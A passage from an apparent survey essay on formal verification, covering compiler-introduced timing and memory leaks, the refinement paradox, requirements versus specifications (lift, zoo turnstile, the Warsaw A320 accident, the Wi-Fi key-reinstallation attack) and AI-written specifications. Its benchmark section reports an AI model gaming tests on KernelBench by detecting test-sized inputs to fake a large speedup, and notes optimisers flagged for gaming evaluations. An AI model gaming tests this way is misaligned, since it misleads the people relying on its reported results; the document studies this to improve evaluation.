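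Turning off all optimisation would prevent this, but D’Silva and colleagues cite a fivefold slowdown. Programmers can instead declare a variable "volatile", which means that the compiler must preserve every read and write of it. CompCert counts these reads and writes as observable events, so a volatile wipe becomes part of Beh(p) and the theorem requires the compiler to keep it. In effect, the programmer has strengthened the specification, but it still does not cover copies of the password in registers or elsewhere in memory. D’Silva and colleagues also warn that developers often misunderstand "volatile" and that some compilers have translated it wrongly. Xu, Lu and colleagues write in *Silent Bugs Matter* that the blame for such bugs is open to dispute, since compiler developers expect users to know all the rules of the language and users may assume that their code is secure.

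Checking the optimiser's output afterwards, as CompCert does for some passes, is much harder for leaks than for wrong answers. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) showed that a checker can determine in polynomial time whether useless writes were removed correctly. Determining whether the removal opened a new leak is PSPACE-hard even for programs with finitely many states, so nobody knows a fast general method for them. For programs in general, no method works in every case. Deng and Namjoshi designed a more cautious version of the optimisation that runs in polynomial time, and proved that it adds no leaks, but it may keep some writes that it could safely have deleted.

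### A comparison that stops early

A login program has to compare the typed password with the correct one. The obvious method compares them character by character from left to right and stops at the first difference, so the longer it takes, the more characters at the start of the guess were right.

Suppose the password has eight characters, each with 95 possibilities. Without timing information, an attacker may need 95⁸ guesses, or about 6.6 × 10¹⁵. With perfect timing information, the attacker can try all 95 possibilities for the first character, keep the one that took longest, and move on to the next. That takes at most 8 × 95 = 760 guesses. Real measurements are noisy, so the attacker must repeat them, but Bernstein and Brumley note that timing attacks have extracted complete cryptographic keys again and again.

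The specification "answer yes exactly when the two passwords are equal" permits a program to stop at the first mismatch. On a random guess, this method compares about 1.01 characters on average, while one that always continues to the end compares eight. An optimiser that minimises average running time will therefore choose the early stop, which leaks information through its running time. Conoly, Erbsen and Chlipala (2025), in *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers*, report that compilers can recognise a comparison deliberately written to run to the end and replace it with a faster one that leaks.

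Leaks can also occur without aggressive optimisation. Conoly and colleagues describe exploitable leaks in Kyber and HQC, two encryption schemes designed to resist quantum computers. At lower optimisation settings, the compiler used a division instruction whose running time depends on the numbers being divided. The specification left the choice of instruction open.

The standard remedy is to prove that a program is *constant-time*. Despite the name, this doesn't mean that every run takes equally long. Let leak(p, x) be a list of everything an attacker might infer from timing when program p runs on input x: each memory address it reads or writes, and which way it goes at each branch. The list also includes the inputs of instructions whose speed depends on them. Let pub(x) be the part of x that isn't secret. Then p is constant-time if, for all inputs x and x′,

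pub(x) = pub(x′) implies leak(p, x) = leak(p, x′).

Conoly and colleagues proved this for a comparison that combines each pair of characters into a number that is 0 only if they are equal. The comparison merges these numbers into one and tests the result only after the last pair. Their theorem covers the machine code and shows that the list depends on the lengths of the two texts and on where the texts and the code are in memory, but not on what the texts contain.

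They used the comparison in a small login program that reads a password one character at a time, checking each time whether the user has pressed Enter. The program reveals the password's length but nothing else about it. If a compiler replaced the check with a table of 256 jump targets, one for each possible character, the jump would reveal the character. The team therefore had to prove that their compiler preserves constant time as well as correct answers. Adapting the compiler's proof took one person about 680 hours. Once the property was specified, proving it for individual programs took only about a tenth of the effort of proving that they used memory safely and had no undefined behaviour.

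Another remedy is to forbid operations that could cause a leak. Fiat Cryptography generates inner loops as straight sequences of instructions without explicit memory access, so Conoly and colleagues consider it trivial to prove the loops constant-time. An optimiser that may only reorder such instructions or replace them with others of fixed duration cannot create this kind of leak, however extensively it searches.

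These proofs cover only the leaks on the list. UW PLSE's *When is a Verified Program Secure?* (2026), a post on a programming-languages research blog, points out that which instructions take a fixed time varies between processors. Many processors also predict which way a branch will go and start executing instructions before the branch condition is computed, which can reveal secrets even when the program is constant-time. Leaks may also start outside the code that the proof covers. Brumley (2026) found one in the way programs load private keys and confirmed it in two widely used cryptographic libraries, OpenSSL and BoringSSL. The leak comes from the specification the libraries follow rather than from the cryptographic operation itself.

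### One secret bit

A program's ordinary output can leak too. Take a program that can read a secret bit h and must output a bit v, with the specification "output any bit":

S = { (h, v) : h and v are each 0 or 1 }

Four programs without any randomness satisfy it:

| Program | Output if h = 0 | Output if h = 1 | What an observer who knows the program learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |
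| Output 1 | 1 | 1 | nothing |
| Output h | 0 | 1 | the secret |
| Output 1 − h | 1 | 0 | the secret |

A proved program may reveal a secret that its specification seems to protect. Suppose a specification allows a program to output either 0 or 1, whatever the value of a secret bit h. The specification seems to keep h secret, but a program that outputs h is a correct refinement of it and reveals h completely. This problem is called the *refinement paradox*. *The Shadow Knows* (Morgan, 2007) sets out to solve it, and *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II* (Kammüller, 2024) describes it as old and difficult.

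Refinement only removes behaviours, so if every behaviour that S permits outputs a bit, every behaviour that remains does too. Secrecy is different because it depends on how behaviours compare with each other. An observer who sees a 0 stays in doubt about h only if the program could have output 0 with either value of h. The program "output h" removes the behaviour in which h is 1 and the output is 0, so an observer who sees a 0 now knows that h is 0.

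An optimiser could easily choose this program. If h is already in the register where the program must leave its answer, "output h" takes no instructions, while "output 0" needs one to clear the register.

A deterministic specification solves the problem. If S permits only "output 0", then every program that satisfies it reveals nothing through its output. The same holds whenever S permits exactly one output for each input, and inputs that differ only in the secret have the same output. The seL4 team similarly made its specification deterministic for the choices that programs could observe. But a deterministic specification leaves the optimiser less freedom. Conoly and colleagues argue that fixing every detail, including timing, would rule out optimisation altogether.

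Morgan keeps the freedom but redefines refinement to track the set H of values that the secret could still have, given everything an observer has seen. After "output any bit", H is {0, 1}. After "output h", it contains only the true value. A refinement may never make H smaller, so the second program no longer refines the first. The size of H also measures partial leaks. If the secret is one of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a program reveals whether it is odd, H shrinks from four values to two.

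Conoly and colleagues instead limit what a choice may depend on. When a program needs temporary memory, their compiler may pick any address, but the choice can depend only on what the program has already leaked. In the one-bit example, a similar rule would allow 0 or 1 but require the same answer for both values of h.

### When tests are the specification

Most AI-written code is tested rather than proved correct. An optimiser that only has to pass the tests can choose any correct program, but it can also choose many programs that are wrong on untested inputs, and some of these are much faster.

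KernelBench is a set of 250 problems that ask a language model to speed up neural-network code for graphics processors. One is ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The original tests used random numbers between 0 and 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had written code that recognised inputs of the size used in the tests and returned them unchanged. The code passed, and its measured speed was 374 times that of the reference program.

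Requiring a proof that the new code always agrees with the reference would have prevented this shortcut, because on an input of −1 the reference returns 0 and the new code returns −1. Zhang and colleagues instead used more tests, including negative inputs, and found that such shortcuts affected 11.6% of the problems.

Three other flaws would have survived a proof:

- The benchmark ran the reference program without a fast mode for multiplying matrices, which users can turn on with one line. With this mode on and the extra tests in place, GPT-5.5's average fell from 1.43 times the speed of the reference to 0.88 times. A proof of equal answers can't show whether a speed comparison is fair.
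- In three problems, the reference program always returned zero. A program that ignored its input and returned zero would be provably correct.
- Of GPT-5.5's correct programs, 28% needed more memory at their peak than the reference did, which the original benchmark had not measured.

Requiring exactly equal answers would also rule out many useful programs. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and good optimisations often change the order. Zhang and colleagues accept differences of up to about 0.001. A proof could use a similar tolerance, but that would let the optimiser speed up the program by using less precise arithmetic.

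Researchers can also use an optimiser to find holes in a specification. In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) ran an AI optimiser on every candidate for NVIDIA's benchmark of similar problems, and dropped those where it could gain speed by exploiting an ambiguity in the definition. They flagged 14.5% of the optimiser's submissions as attempts to game the evaluation. This method automates Chlipala's competitor test and has the same limit.

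### Attacks that nobody has to list

A specification may therefore seem to need an endless list of prohibitions, and security engineers do often work through attacks one at a time. In a buffer overflow, for example, an attacker sends more data than an array can hold. The excess may overwrite the return address, where the processor continues after the current function, so the attacker can choose what runs next. One defence is a *stack canary*, a value between the array and the return address. The function checks this value before returning, and the program stops if it has changed.

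Monniaux added canaries to a version of CompCert. In one test, a function wrote 12 entries into an array of ten. With the official compiler, the program jumped to a function it should not have run. With canaries, it stopped with an error message. Monniaux also proved that the canaries do not change what correct programs do. The proof doesn't show that canaries stop attacks, because writing past the end of an array is undefined behaviour, which CompCert's theorem does not cover. In the programs the theorem covers, the canary check never fails, so a later optimisation could delete it and the theorem would still hold.

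In *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* (2026), Chlipala argues that a proof about the program itself makes such lists unnecessary. If an attacker could make the program p run arbitrary code, the attacker could make it produce any behaviour b that the programming language can express but S forbids. Then b would be in Beh(p), but the proof shows that Beh(p) ⊆ S, so no such attack exists.

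Chlipala's example is an internet service that adds positive numbers. Its specification might require only that every output be positive. If attackers could inject code, they could make the service return zero. The proof covers every possible input, including malicious ones, so it rules out code injection through a buffer overflow, a database query or a technique that nobody has invented yet. Whoever wrote the specification didn't need to know about any of these. Chlipala extends the argument to attackers who overwrite stored data or tamper with sensor readings. If they could make the system break its specification this way, the proof would have failed.

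This is a strong reply to the worry about endless lists, but it rules out only attacks that give the attacker enough control to violate S. A service that runs any program a user sends it, and replaces every output that isn't positive with 1, satisfies Chlipala's weak specification. An attacker can't make it return zero, but has little reason to want to. They can still use it for any calculation, or have it read a customer's secret number k and return k + 1.

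Chlipala's stricter specification requires the correct sum for every request. If it covers everything the service sends, an attacker can no longer learn k from the content of the answers. But the service could still leak a secret bit by replying to "2 + 3" after one millisecond if the bit is 0 and after two if it is 1. Chlipala concedes that people sometimes overlook a whole dimension of a specification, such as timing leaks. The earlier post on genies says that a proof rules out fatal flaws only "in dimensions that it tracks".

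The argument also applies to attacks by outsiders, not by the program's author. An AI that writes the program does not need to inject code, because it can include from the start anything that S permits. The proof guarantees exactly that Beh(p) ⊆ S, so an owner who worries about the AI itself has to know which harms S permits.

Some of that knowledge has to be supplied only once. After researchers recognised timing as a danger, they could define leak(p, x) for a whole programming language and use it for every program. But somebody still has to choose pub(x) for each program. In the login example, Conoly and colleagues treated the password's characters as secret and its length as public. The compiler cannot make that distinction, because it depends on what an attacker could do with the length.

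## Why do specifications depend on facts about the world?

Almost every specification depends on facts about the world, such as what an attacker could do with a password's length. In the 1990s, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out where these facts enter. Zave later summed up one of their papers by writing that, for requirements, the environment "is the only thing".

### Requirements, specifications and domain knowledge

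Michael Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, uses a lift as an example. The requirement, R, is what people want to be true in the world: when someone presses a button, the lift comes to that floor. R doesn't mention a computer. The specification, S, covers only the events and states that the computer shares with its surroundings, which here are the commands to the motor and the signals from a sensor at each floor. Domain knowledge, W, consists of environment assumptions about how the surroundings behave whatever the program does. S is good enough if

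W, S ⊢ R.

The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from W and S by logic alone. If the argument needs one more fact about lifts, that fact has to go into W.

In Jackson's lift, the sensor at a floor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it. If the motor stops while the car is rising, the car coasts up another 8 inches. Both facts belong to W. S requires the program to stop the motor when the sensor comes on. A rising car is then 8.25 inches below the floor, so it comes to rest 0.25 inches below it. If the brakes wear out and the car coasts 12 inches instead, it stops 3.75 inches above the floor and passengers may trip, even though the program behaves as it did before.

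Proving that a program p satisfies S means proving that Beh(p) ⊆ S. This formula doesn't include W, so the proof remains valid even if the lift's brakes are worn.

Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, in effect separates four questions about a finished system:

1. Does the program satisfy S?
2. Do W and S entail R?
3. Is W true, and does it include every relevant fact?
4. Does R include everything people want?

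If people write R, S and W precisely enough, a machine could in principle answer questions 1 and 2. Questions 3 and 4 require judgement about the world, and two careful people may disagree on them. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a research survey, likewise concludes that validating requirements depends heavily on domain knowledge.

A requirement usually can't serve as a specification. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) shows why with a turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, so the number of entries must never exceed the number of coins. But the turnstile's computer can't sense entries, only coins and the first push on the barrier, and it can lock or unlock the barrier. Jackson and Zave therefore say that a specification may mention only events that the computer shares with the world, it may constrain only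 events that the computer controls, and its conditions may depend only on the past.

W helps to turn the requirement into something that obeys these rules. Every entry follows a push of its own, and nobody can push a locked barrier. If the program keeps the barrier locked whenever there have been as many pushes as coins, then

entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins.

The words in these formulas also need a link to the world. Jackson and Zave define an entry as a visitor pushing the barrier all the way. By this definition, a child who climbs over the barrier hasn't entered. The formula still holds even though the child is in the zoo without having paid.

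Ordinary business software depends on facts about the world too. Jackson's 1997 paper describes a warehouse program that adds up all deliveries and subtracts everything sent out. The result equals the number of items on the shelves only if nobody steals any, which no work on the program's arithmetic can establish.

The account also supports part of the closed-domain argument. Jackson defines a specification as containing enough information for programmers to build the machine "without further environment knowledge". The lift's programmer doesn't have to know that the car coasts for 8 inches, but whoever placed the sensor 8.25 inches below the floor did. Premise 3, that finding the program requires no facts about the world, can be true because somebody has already used those facts to choose S.

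### Reverse thrust on a wet runway

After landing, a jet aircraft can slow down by redirecting its engines' thrust forwards. Doing this in the air is extremely dangerous. Easterbrook, who credits the example to Jackson, states the requirement as follows: reverse thrust should be available when, and only when, the aircraft is moving on the runway. The software can't sense whether the aircraft is moving on the runway, but sensors on the wheels send pulses when the wheels turn.

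At any moment, each of these statements is either true or false:

- V: reverse thrust is available.
- P: the software is receiving wheel pulses.
- T: the wheels are turning.
- M: the aircraft is moving on the runway.

With ⇔ for "exactly when", the three parts are

R: V ⇔ M

S: V ⇔ P

W: P ⇔ T and T ⇔ M.

By S, reverse thrust is available exactly when there are pulses. By W, there are pulses exactly when the wheels turn, and the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. So V ⇔ P ⇔ T ⇔ M, which gives R.

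On a very wet runway, the tyres can slide on a film of water without turning, which is called aquaplaning. M is then true and T is false, so W is false. There are no pulses, so the software keeps reverse thrust off, as S requires, and the pilot can't use it even though the plane is moving along the runway. R has failed, although the program satisfies S and the derivation contains no mistake.

R combines two demands, and water on the runway prevents only one of them from being met. The first is that reverse thrust never be available in the air, or V ⇒ M, where ⇒ means "only if". Its derivation, V ⇒ P ⇒ T ⇒ M, assumes that the wheels turn only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. This is still true when the wheels slide without turning, but it would be false if they turned in flight, for example because mice were using them for exercise, as Easterbrook imagines. The second demand, that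 reverse thrust always be available on the runway, or M ⇒ V, needs the converse assumption that the wheels always turn when the aircraft is moving on the runway, which is false when they slide on water. Engineers can therefore sometimes protect the more important half of a requirement with a weaker W, which is more likely to be true.

### The Warsaw accident

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw in heavy rain and hit an embankment. One of the two pilots and one passenger died. In *A Direct Path to Dependable Software*, Daniel Jackson (2009) presents the accident as a case of missing wheel pulses, and notes that his account is simplified.

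According to the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), the actual rule for reverse thrust required the shock absorbers on both main landing gear legs to be compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. Wheel speed was not part of this condition, but it did matter for the ground spoilers, wing panels that help slow an aircraft. They could open if both shock absorbers were compressed or if the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots.

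The pilots had been warned of sudden changes in the wind, so they approached about 20 knots faster than usual. They banked right against a crosswind, and the right leg touched down first. For nine seconds the wings still carried so much of the weight that the left leg didn't register a landing.

| Seconds after first touch | Metres from start of runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | Right leg registers the runway |
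| 9 | 1,525 | Left leg registers it; spoilers and reverse thrust unlock |
| 11 | 1,680 | Spoilers fully open |
| about 13 | about 1,830 | Wheel brakes begin to work |
| 14 | 1,900 | Reverse thrust at full permitted power |
| 31 | 2,800 | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |

The aircraft covered 755 metres in those nine seconds. At its average deceleration afterwards, it would have needed about 310 metres more runway to stop.

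The failed assumption was therefore that both shock absorbers are compressed exactly when the aircraft is on the runway. Water mattered too, since the aircraft was probably aquaplaning from the start and braked poorly, but it didn't hold back the reverse thrust. The textbook example names the wrong sensor, but its logic is right. *Reliability requirements*, a section of a software engineering textbook, reports that the inquiry showed the software had met its specification. The commission didn't say this, though the times it recorded are consistent with the rules it described.

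The commission named the crew's decisions, rather than the software, as the cause, but added that the aircraft's design had limited the crew's use of the brakes. The crew landed with a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10, although they could still have broken off the landing. The airline's manual allowed the extra speed but didn't explain how to calculate the longer landing distance. So the braking rule depended on assumptions about pilots and manuals as well as shock absorbers.

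The crew could not override the rule, and the commission recommended that Airbus look into an override for emergencies. Another possible change, unlocking reverse thrust when either leg is compressed, would have made it available nine seconds earlier in Warsaw. But suppose the switch on each leg wrongly signals a landing on one flight in 10,000, and the two switches fail independently. A rule that needs both signals would then unlock reverse thrust in the air on one flight in 100 million, while a rule that needs only one would do so on about one in 5,000. To choose S sensibly, engineers need to know how often switches fail and how often aircraft land on one leg, which they can't learn from the code.

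Daniel Jackson advises stating the critical property in terms of the world, such as "on the ground", rather than in terms of signals. The engineers then have to write down the assumption that connects the signals to that property, and someone may notice if it's false.

### Faults in verified systems

Nobody needs a thunderstorm to find a false assumption behind a proof. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for them in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems in which several computers cooperate over a network, by reading the code and testing the running programs. They found 16 bugs:

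- Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the operating system, the disk and the network. In Verdi, for example, a crash at the moment when a server was saving its state could lose data.
- Three were in specifications. One specification failed to require that each request take effect exactly once.
- Two were in the tools that ran the proofs, and could make a failed check look like a success.

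The researchers found no bugs in the proved protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate. This is strong evidence that the proofs worked. But most of the bugs they found elsewhere could crash servers, lose data or give clients wrong answers, so proving the protocols correct was not enough to protect users.

A 2017 attack on Wi-Fi shows how much damage one omission in a specification can do. When a phone joins a protected network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, called a handshake, to agree on a fresh key. Researchers had proved in 2005 that the key stays secret and that each side can be sure of the other's identity. Vanhoef and Piessens's *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017) describes how they read other people's traffic without breaking either guarantee.

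The phone answers the third message with the fourth and then installs the key. If the fourth message gets lost, the access point sends the third again. An attacker can block the fourth message on purpose. Many devices responded to the repeated third message by installing the same key again, which also reset the counter that numbers their packets. Wi-Fi encrypts each packet by combining it with a stream of bits computed from the key and the counter, so after a reset the same stream k recurs. If a and b are two messages encrypted with k, and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ, then

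(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b.

The stream cancels out, so an attacker who can guess a, perhaps because it is a standard web request, can work out b without learning the key.

The proof's model ended with the agreement on a key, so it didn't cover when or how many times a device installs that key. The requirement was that outsiders can't read the traffic. A secret key ensures this only if no device uses the same key and counter value twice, and the proof didn't include that assumption.

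### Restricting where a program can run

When engineers find that an assumption is sometimes false, they can describe the world more accurately or make sure the program runs only where the assumption is true. Easterbrook illustrates the second option with a door that opens with a password. It may work well in an office, where people remember their passwords and keep them private. In a care home where residents forget their passwords and share them, the same correct program lets in the wrong people. Writing down W, the assumptions about the world, gives the owner a record of where the system is fit for use.

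Such restrictions have drawbacks. *BP* (Murray and van Oorschot 2018), a paper on the side effects of proofs, uses the seL4 kernel as an example. The kernel's confidentiality theorem requires device interrupts to be off, which makes sense for a builder who fears leaks through interrupts. Another builder may trust everyone who wrote the programs and want only to keep the programs' memory separate. A weaker theorem would suit this builder better, but nobody had proved one, so the builder had to either give up interrupts or do without the guarantee.

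Researchers sometimes change the program as well. WireGuard is a protocol for private connections over the internet. To prove it secure by standard methods, Dowling and Paterson added a message to it. Murray and van Oorschot point out that outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the extra message stopped a real attack or only made the proof possible.

Murray and van Oorschot suggest comparing two sets. P contains all the changes and restrictions that a proof needs, and A contains those that would stop attacks in the real world. Ideally P = A. If P contains things that A doesn't, users may lose speed or convenience and get no extra security. If A contains things that P doesn't, attacks remain that the proof can't reveal. A change made for a proof can even do harm. The developers of seL4 noted that the scheduler they added for the confidentiality proof might open new timing leaks. Murray and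 van Oorschot found hardly any research on how large these sets are for actual systems, so nobody knows how often the security gained justifies the lost speed or convenience.

### Can better models close the gaps?

A supporter of formal methods can reply, with good evidence, that each of these faults has a remedy and that the same remedy can serve many later projects. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the boundary between proved and unproved code that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. In 2020 Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger analysed a much more detailed model of Wi-Fi security that included key installation, and proved that the corrected protocol resists the 2017 attack.

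Murray and van Oorschot describe a similar case in seL4. The paper on its confidentiality proof warned that the kernel might fail to clear some part of the processor that the kernel itself never reads. Within a month, Anna Lyons found such a part on the processor for which the team had verified seL4. One program could have used it to send signals to another. The team then searched for similar parts they had missed, using a formal model of the whole Arm instruction set that other researchers had tested against real processors.

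In these cases, people had designed the network protocol or instruction set they needed to describe, and somebody had written down most of its rules. The supporter's case is strongest here, but even these rules have gaps. Arm's manual leaves the results of some instructions "unknown", meaning they may vary from one moment to the next. Murray and van Oorschot describe a formal model that represents every such result by one fixed value. In that model, one could almost certainly prove that an instruction always returns the same unknown value, but nobody should rely on that in a real processor. They consider the simplification harmless for the theorems the model was meant to support, but a reader has to study about 7,000 lines of definitions to notice it.

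A computer can also physically behave in ways that its model rules out. People who model computers normally assume that a memory cell changes only when a program writes to it. In a *row-hammer* attack, a program accesses some cells so often that the charge in neighbouring cells changes. A proof that relies on the usual assumption is still valid for the model, but it no longer guarantees that the real computer is secure.

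Jackson doubted that anyone could fully describe the world beyond the machine. He wrote in 1997 that any general statement about the environment may have an unlimited number of exceptions. In a later essay, *Engineering and Software Engineering*, he also rejects Dijkstra's idea of the specification as a firewall. One objection is that a programmer who has to print the first thousand primes must know what a prime is, but this is mathematical knowledge, which a closed domain can include. The more serious objection is that parts of a program also affect each other through the world. If one part controls a building's heating and another its windows, each changes the temperature that the other responds to. Nobody can specify either part properly without describing how the building warms and cools.

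Andrew Dickson argues more broadly against plans to prove AI systems safe. Proofs apply to systems of symbols with complete rules, which physics, chemistry and biology lack. Even with such rules, a proof about an actual event would need detailed data about the starting conditions. Dickson's example is the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal methods to check the program for internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing.

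Steve Omohundro, co-author of the vericoding plan, replies that the standard model of particle physics and general relativity together give physicists a complete set of rules for everyday events. Engineers have more convenient models of fluids, materials and circuits, based on experiments and the basic laws, and some researchers are now writing such models in Lean. Omohundro also argues that nobody has to prove arbitrary systems safe, because people can design new ones whose safety is easy to prove.

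The appeal to particle physics doesn't answer Dickson's point about data. Even if physicists could calculate a tyre's grip on wet asphalt from the basic laws, in Warsaw they would still have needed to know how much water lay on the runway. The commission, with months to investigate, estimated that 3 to 4 mm of rain had fallen and found the depth of the uneven layer of water on the runway "difficult to define". The software had no measurement of that depth.

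Omohundro's point about design is more persuasive. As with the temperature limit, engineers don't have to predict the depth of the water if they can show that the aircraft will stop whenever the depth is below some generous limit. Airports can check such a limit before each landing. But somebody has to notice that water matters, choose the limit, and keep aircraft away when the water is deeper. The designer would also have needed to anticipate a landing on one leg of the landing gear, a tailwind above the permitted speed, and a manual with a missing correction.

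## Can AI systems write the specifications?

In most of the projects described so far, people wrote the specification, and they needed knowledge that no proof could supply, such as how far a lift coasts after its motor stops. If AI could write specifications too, people would only have to explain in ordinary language what they wanted.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) defines the task as automatically translating what a user informally wants into specifications that a machine can check. Suppose a user asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list of integers. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could return 1, 2, 3, 4, keeping one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, dropping every number that occurs more than once. Both readings are easy to state in logic. A human programmer could ask the user which one they meant or infer it from the rest of the project. A language model typically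 keeps one copy, which may not be what the user meant.

### Type-checking

Lean's type-checker rejects a specification that uses an undefined name or compares a number with a list. Type-checking depends only on the specification and the definitions it uses, so it can't show that the specification matches the request. For example, S₁, the sorting specification that accepts an empty list as the output for every input, passes type-checking.

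The same thing happens in specifications that people wrote with care. CLEVER is a set of 161 programming tasks in Lean, each with a human-written reference specification. One task asks for the area of a triangle with base a and height h. The reference lacks a pair of brackets, so it constrains the answer only when a is 0. Nair, Liu and colleagues point out in *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) that for a = 2 and h = 3, the reference accepts 999 as well as the correct answer, 3.

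Nair and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write specifications for 350 tasks, including those in CLEVER, using four set-ups. Between 69% and 96% of attempts produced a specification that type-checked, depending on the set-up and the tasks. The share that also matched the request cannot be higher than this.

### Soundness and completeness

Let I be the set of all (input, output) pairs that the user would accept. A specification S is sound if it accepts every correct output, and complete if it rejects every wrong one:

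sound: I ⊆ S

complete: S ⊆ I

A proof about a program p shows that Beh(p) ⊆ S. If S is complete, then Beh(p) ⊆ S ⊆ I, so the user will accept everything the program does. If S is unsound, the checker may reject good programs, which is a nuisance but does less harm than an incomplete S.

Nobody can write out I in full, so researchers estimate both properties from test cases. They estimate soundness by counting how many correct outputs S accepts, and completeness by altering those outputs and counting how many of the altered ones S rejects.

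For example, suppose a user wants the numbers that two lists have in common, each listed once. Take two test cases and alter each correct output in three ways:

| Input lists | Correct output | One number missing | One number too many | One number repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3 | 2 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 2, 3 |
| 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 | 2 | (empty) | 2, 3 | 2, 2 |

Now compare three specifications:

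- **Loose:** every number in the output is in both lists, and none occurs twice.
- **With repeats:** each number occurs in the output as often as in whichever list has fewer copies of it.
- **Exact:** a number is in the output exactly when it is in both lists, and none occurs twice.

| Specification | Correct outputs accepted | Altered outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 2 of 2 | 4 of 6 |
| With repeats | 1 of 2 | 5 of 6 |
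| Exact | 2 of 2 | 6 of 6 |

The loose specification accepts both outputs with a number missing and would accept an empty output for any input. GPT-4 once wrote this specification, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". According to Lahiri, an automated check with altered outputs revealed the mistake.

The scores depend on which alterations the researchers think of. Without the column of missing numbers, the loose specification would have scored 4 out of 4. If they had also reordered 2, 3 as 3, 2, the exact specification would have accepted the change and scored 6 out of 7. Accepting it is a fault only if the user cares about the order.

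These scores can also miss a whole part of the specification. Many specifications include a precondition, which defines the inputs the program must handle. Nair and colleagues wrote a specification whose rule for outputs scored 100% on both counts, but whose precondition excluded every input the program was supposed to handle. A program could satisfy it and still be wrong on all of those inputs. They constructed this example themselves and didn't measure how often AI makes the same mistake.

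### Programming puzzles

Testing a specification can be harder than testing a program. For example, "the output is a permutation of the input" means that some rearrangement exists, but doesn't include a procedure for checking for one. *AuxSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) therefore pairs each logical specification with a version that a computer can run, such as one that counts how often each number occurs. A theorem states that the two versions agree on all valid inputs. Running the tests then takes little enough compute to reward a model thousands of times during training.

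Wang and colleagues trained two open-weight models this way and tested them on 300 new problems from the programming site LeetCode. They counted a specification as acceptable if it compiled, passed the tests and satisfied AI judges. The larger model wrote an acceptable specification on its first attempt 65.7% of the time, up from 4.5% before training. Claude Opus 5, the best of the general models they tested, did so 57.7% of the time.

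Human experts then looked for errors that these checks had missed. They confirmed 90 of 100 accepted specifications from the trained models. The other ten all had errors in the part that defines valid inputs, where Nair and colleagues had shown that testing outputs can miss a fault. The 300 problems came with AI-written reference specifications and programs, and 22 of these needed corrections. In nine cases, the logical and runnable versions shared a misunderstanding of the problem, so proving that they agreed couldn't have revealed it.

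People don't necessarily write better specifications than AI. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used AI agents to audit the CLEVER benchmark and found apparent errors in 80 of its 161 human-written reference specifications. The benchmark's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings. Over several attempts, the best agent wrote specifications that the audit judged valid for 98.8% of the tasks, although the agents largely made that judgement themselves. On puzzles of this size, AI now seems to write specifications at least as reliably as the people who made the benchmark.

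### Operating systems and distributed systems

Real systems are larger, and their descriptions omit more. *OSVBench* (2025) is a benchmark built on Hyperkernel, a verified operating-system kernel with 50 system calls. A model receives a call's description and C code, which sometimes contains a deliberate bug, and must specify what the call should do. The best model in the original tests succeeded on 55% of the 245 tasks.

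In *BODHI*, Chang and Li (2026) raised the score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 75% to 97% by adding a 519-line guide to the prompt. Much of the guide covers notation, but some covers hardware. For example, the tables that translate memory addresses for devices store them in a different form from the processor's tables, and without the guide the model used the processor's formula for both. However, Chang and Li drew the guide from correct specifications of the same system calls the model was tested on, so people had to specify the kernel before the AI could do it this well.

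Engineers often use a language called TLA⁺ to specify systems in which many things happen at once. A TLA⁺ specification describes how a system may move from one state to the next, and a program called a model checker then explores every state that a small version of the system can reach. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on writing TLA⁺ from short descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote valid TLA⁺ 87% of the time, but only 16% of its specifications passed the model checker. Three leading models produced 30 specifications that passed, but nine of these described a system that never leaves its first state and so breaks few rules.

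Part of the low score comes from the grading. In *ALIAS*, a later study by the same group (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 passed 28% of a similar set of tasks, but 78 of the 111 tasks required the model to use at least one exact name that the description never mentioned. *ALIAS* therefore also checked whether the new specification allowed exactly the same behaviours as the reference, so a specification of a system that never moves would fail.

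AI does much better when it can study the code and test its own work. In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) had models describe existing systems in TLA⁺. Claude Sonnet 4 described a simple lock perfectly, but its best description of Etcd's version of Raft, a protocol that keeps identical logs on several computers, matched recorded runs for only 15% of the code's actions.

A year later, some of the same researchers built Specula, in which AI agents write a description of a system, compare it with recorded runs and repair it until the two match. The agents also use the system's documents, tests and users' bug reports to infer rules it should obey. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports 249 bugs in 48 open-source systems, each reproduced in the actual code. The researchers reported 89 of them to developers, who have so far confirmed 68. These specifications are clearly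 useful, but even an incomplete specification can reveal bugs.

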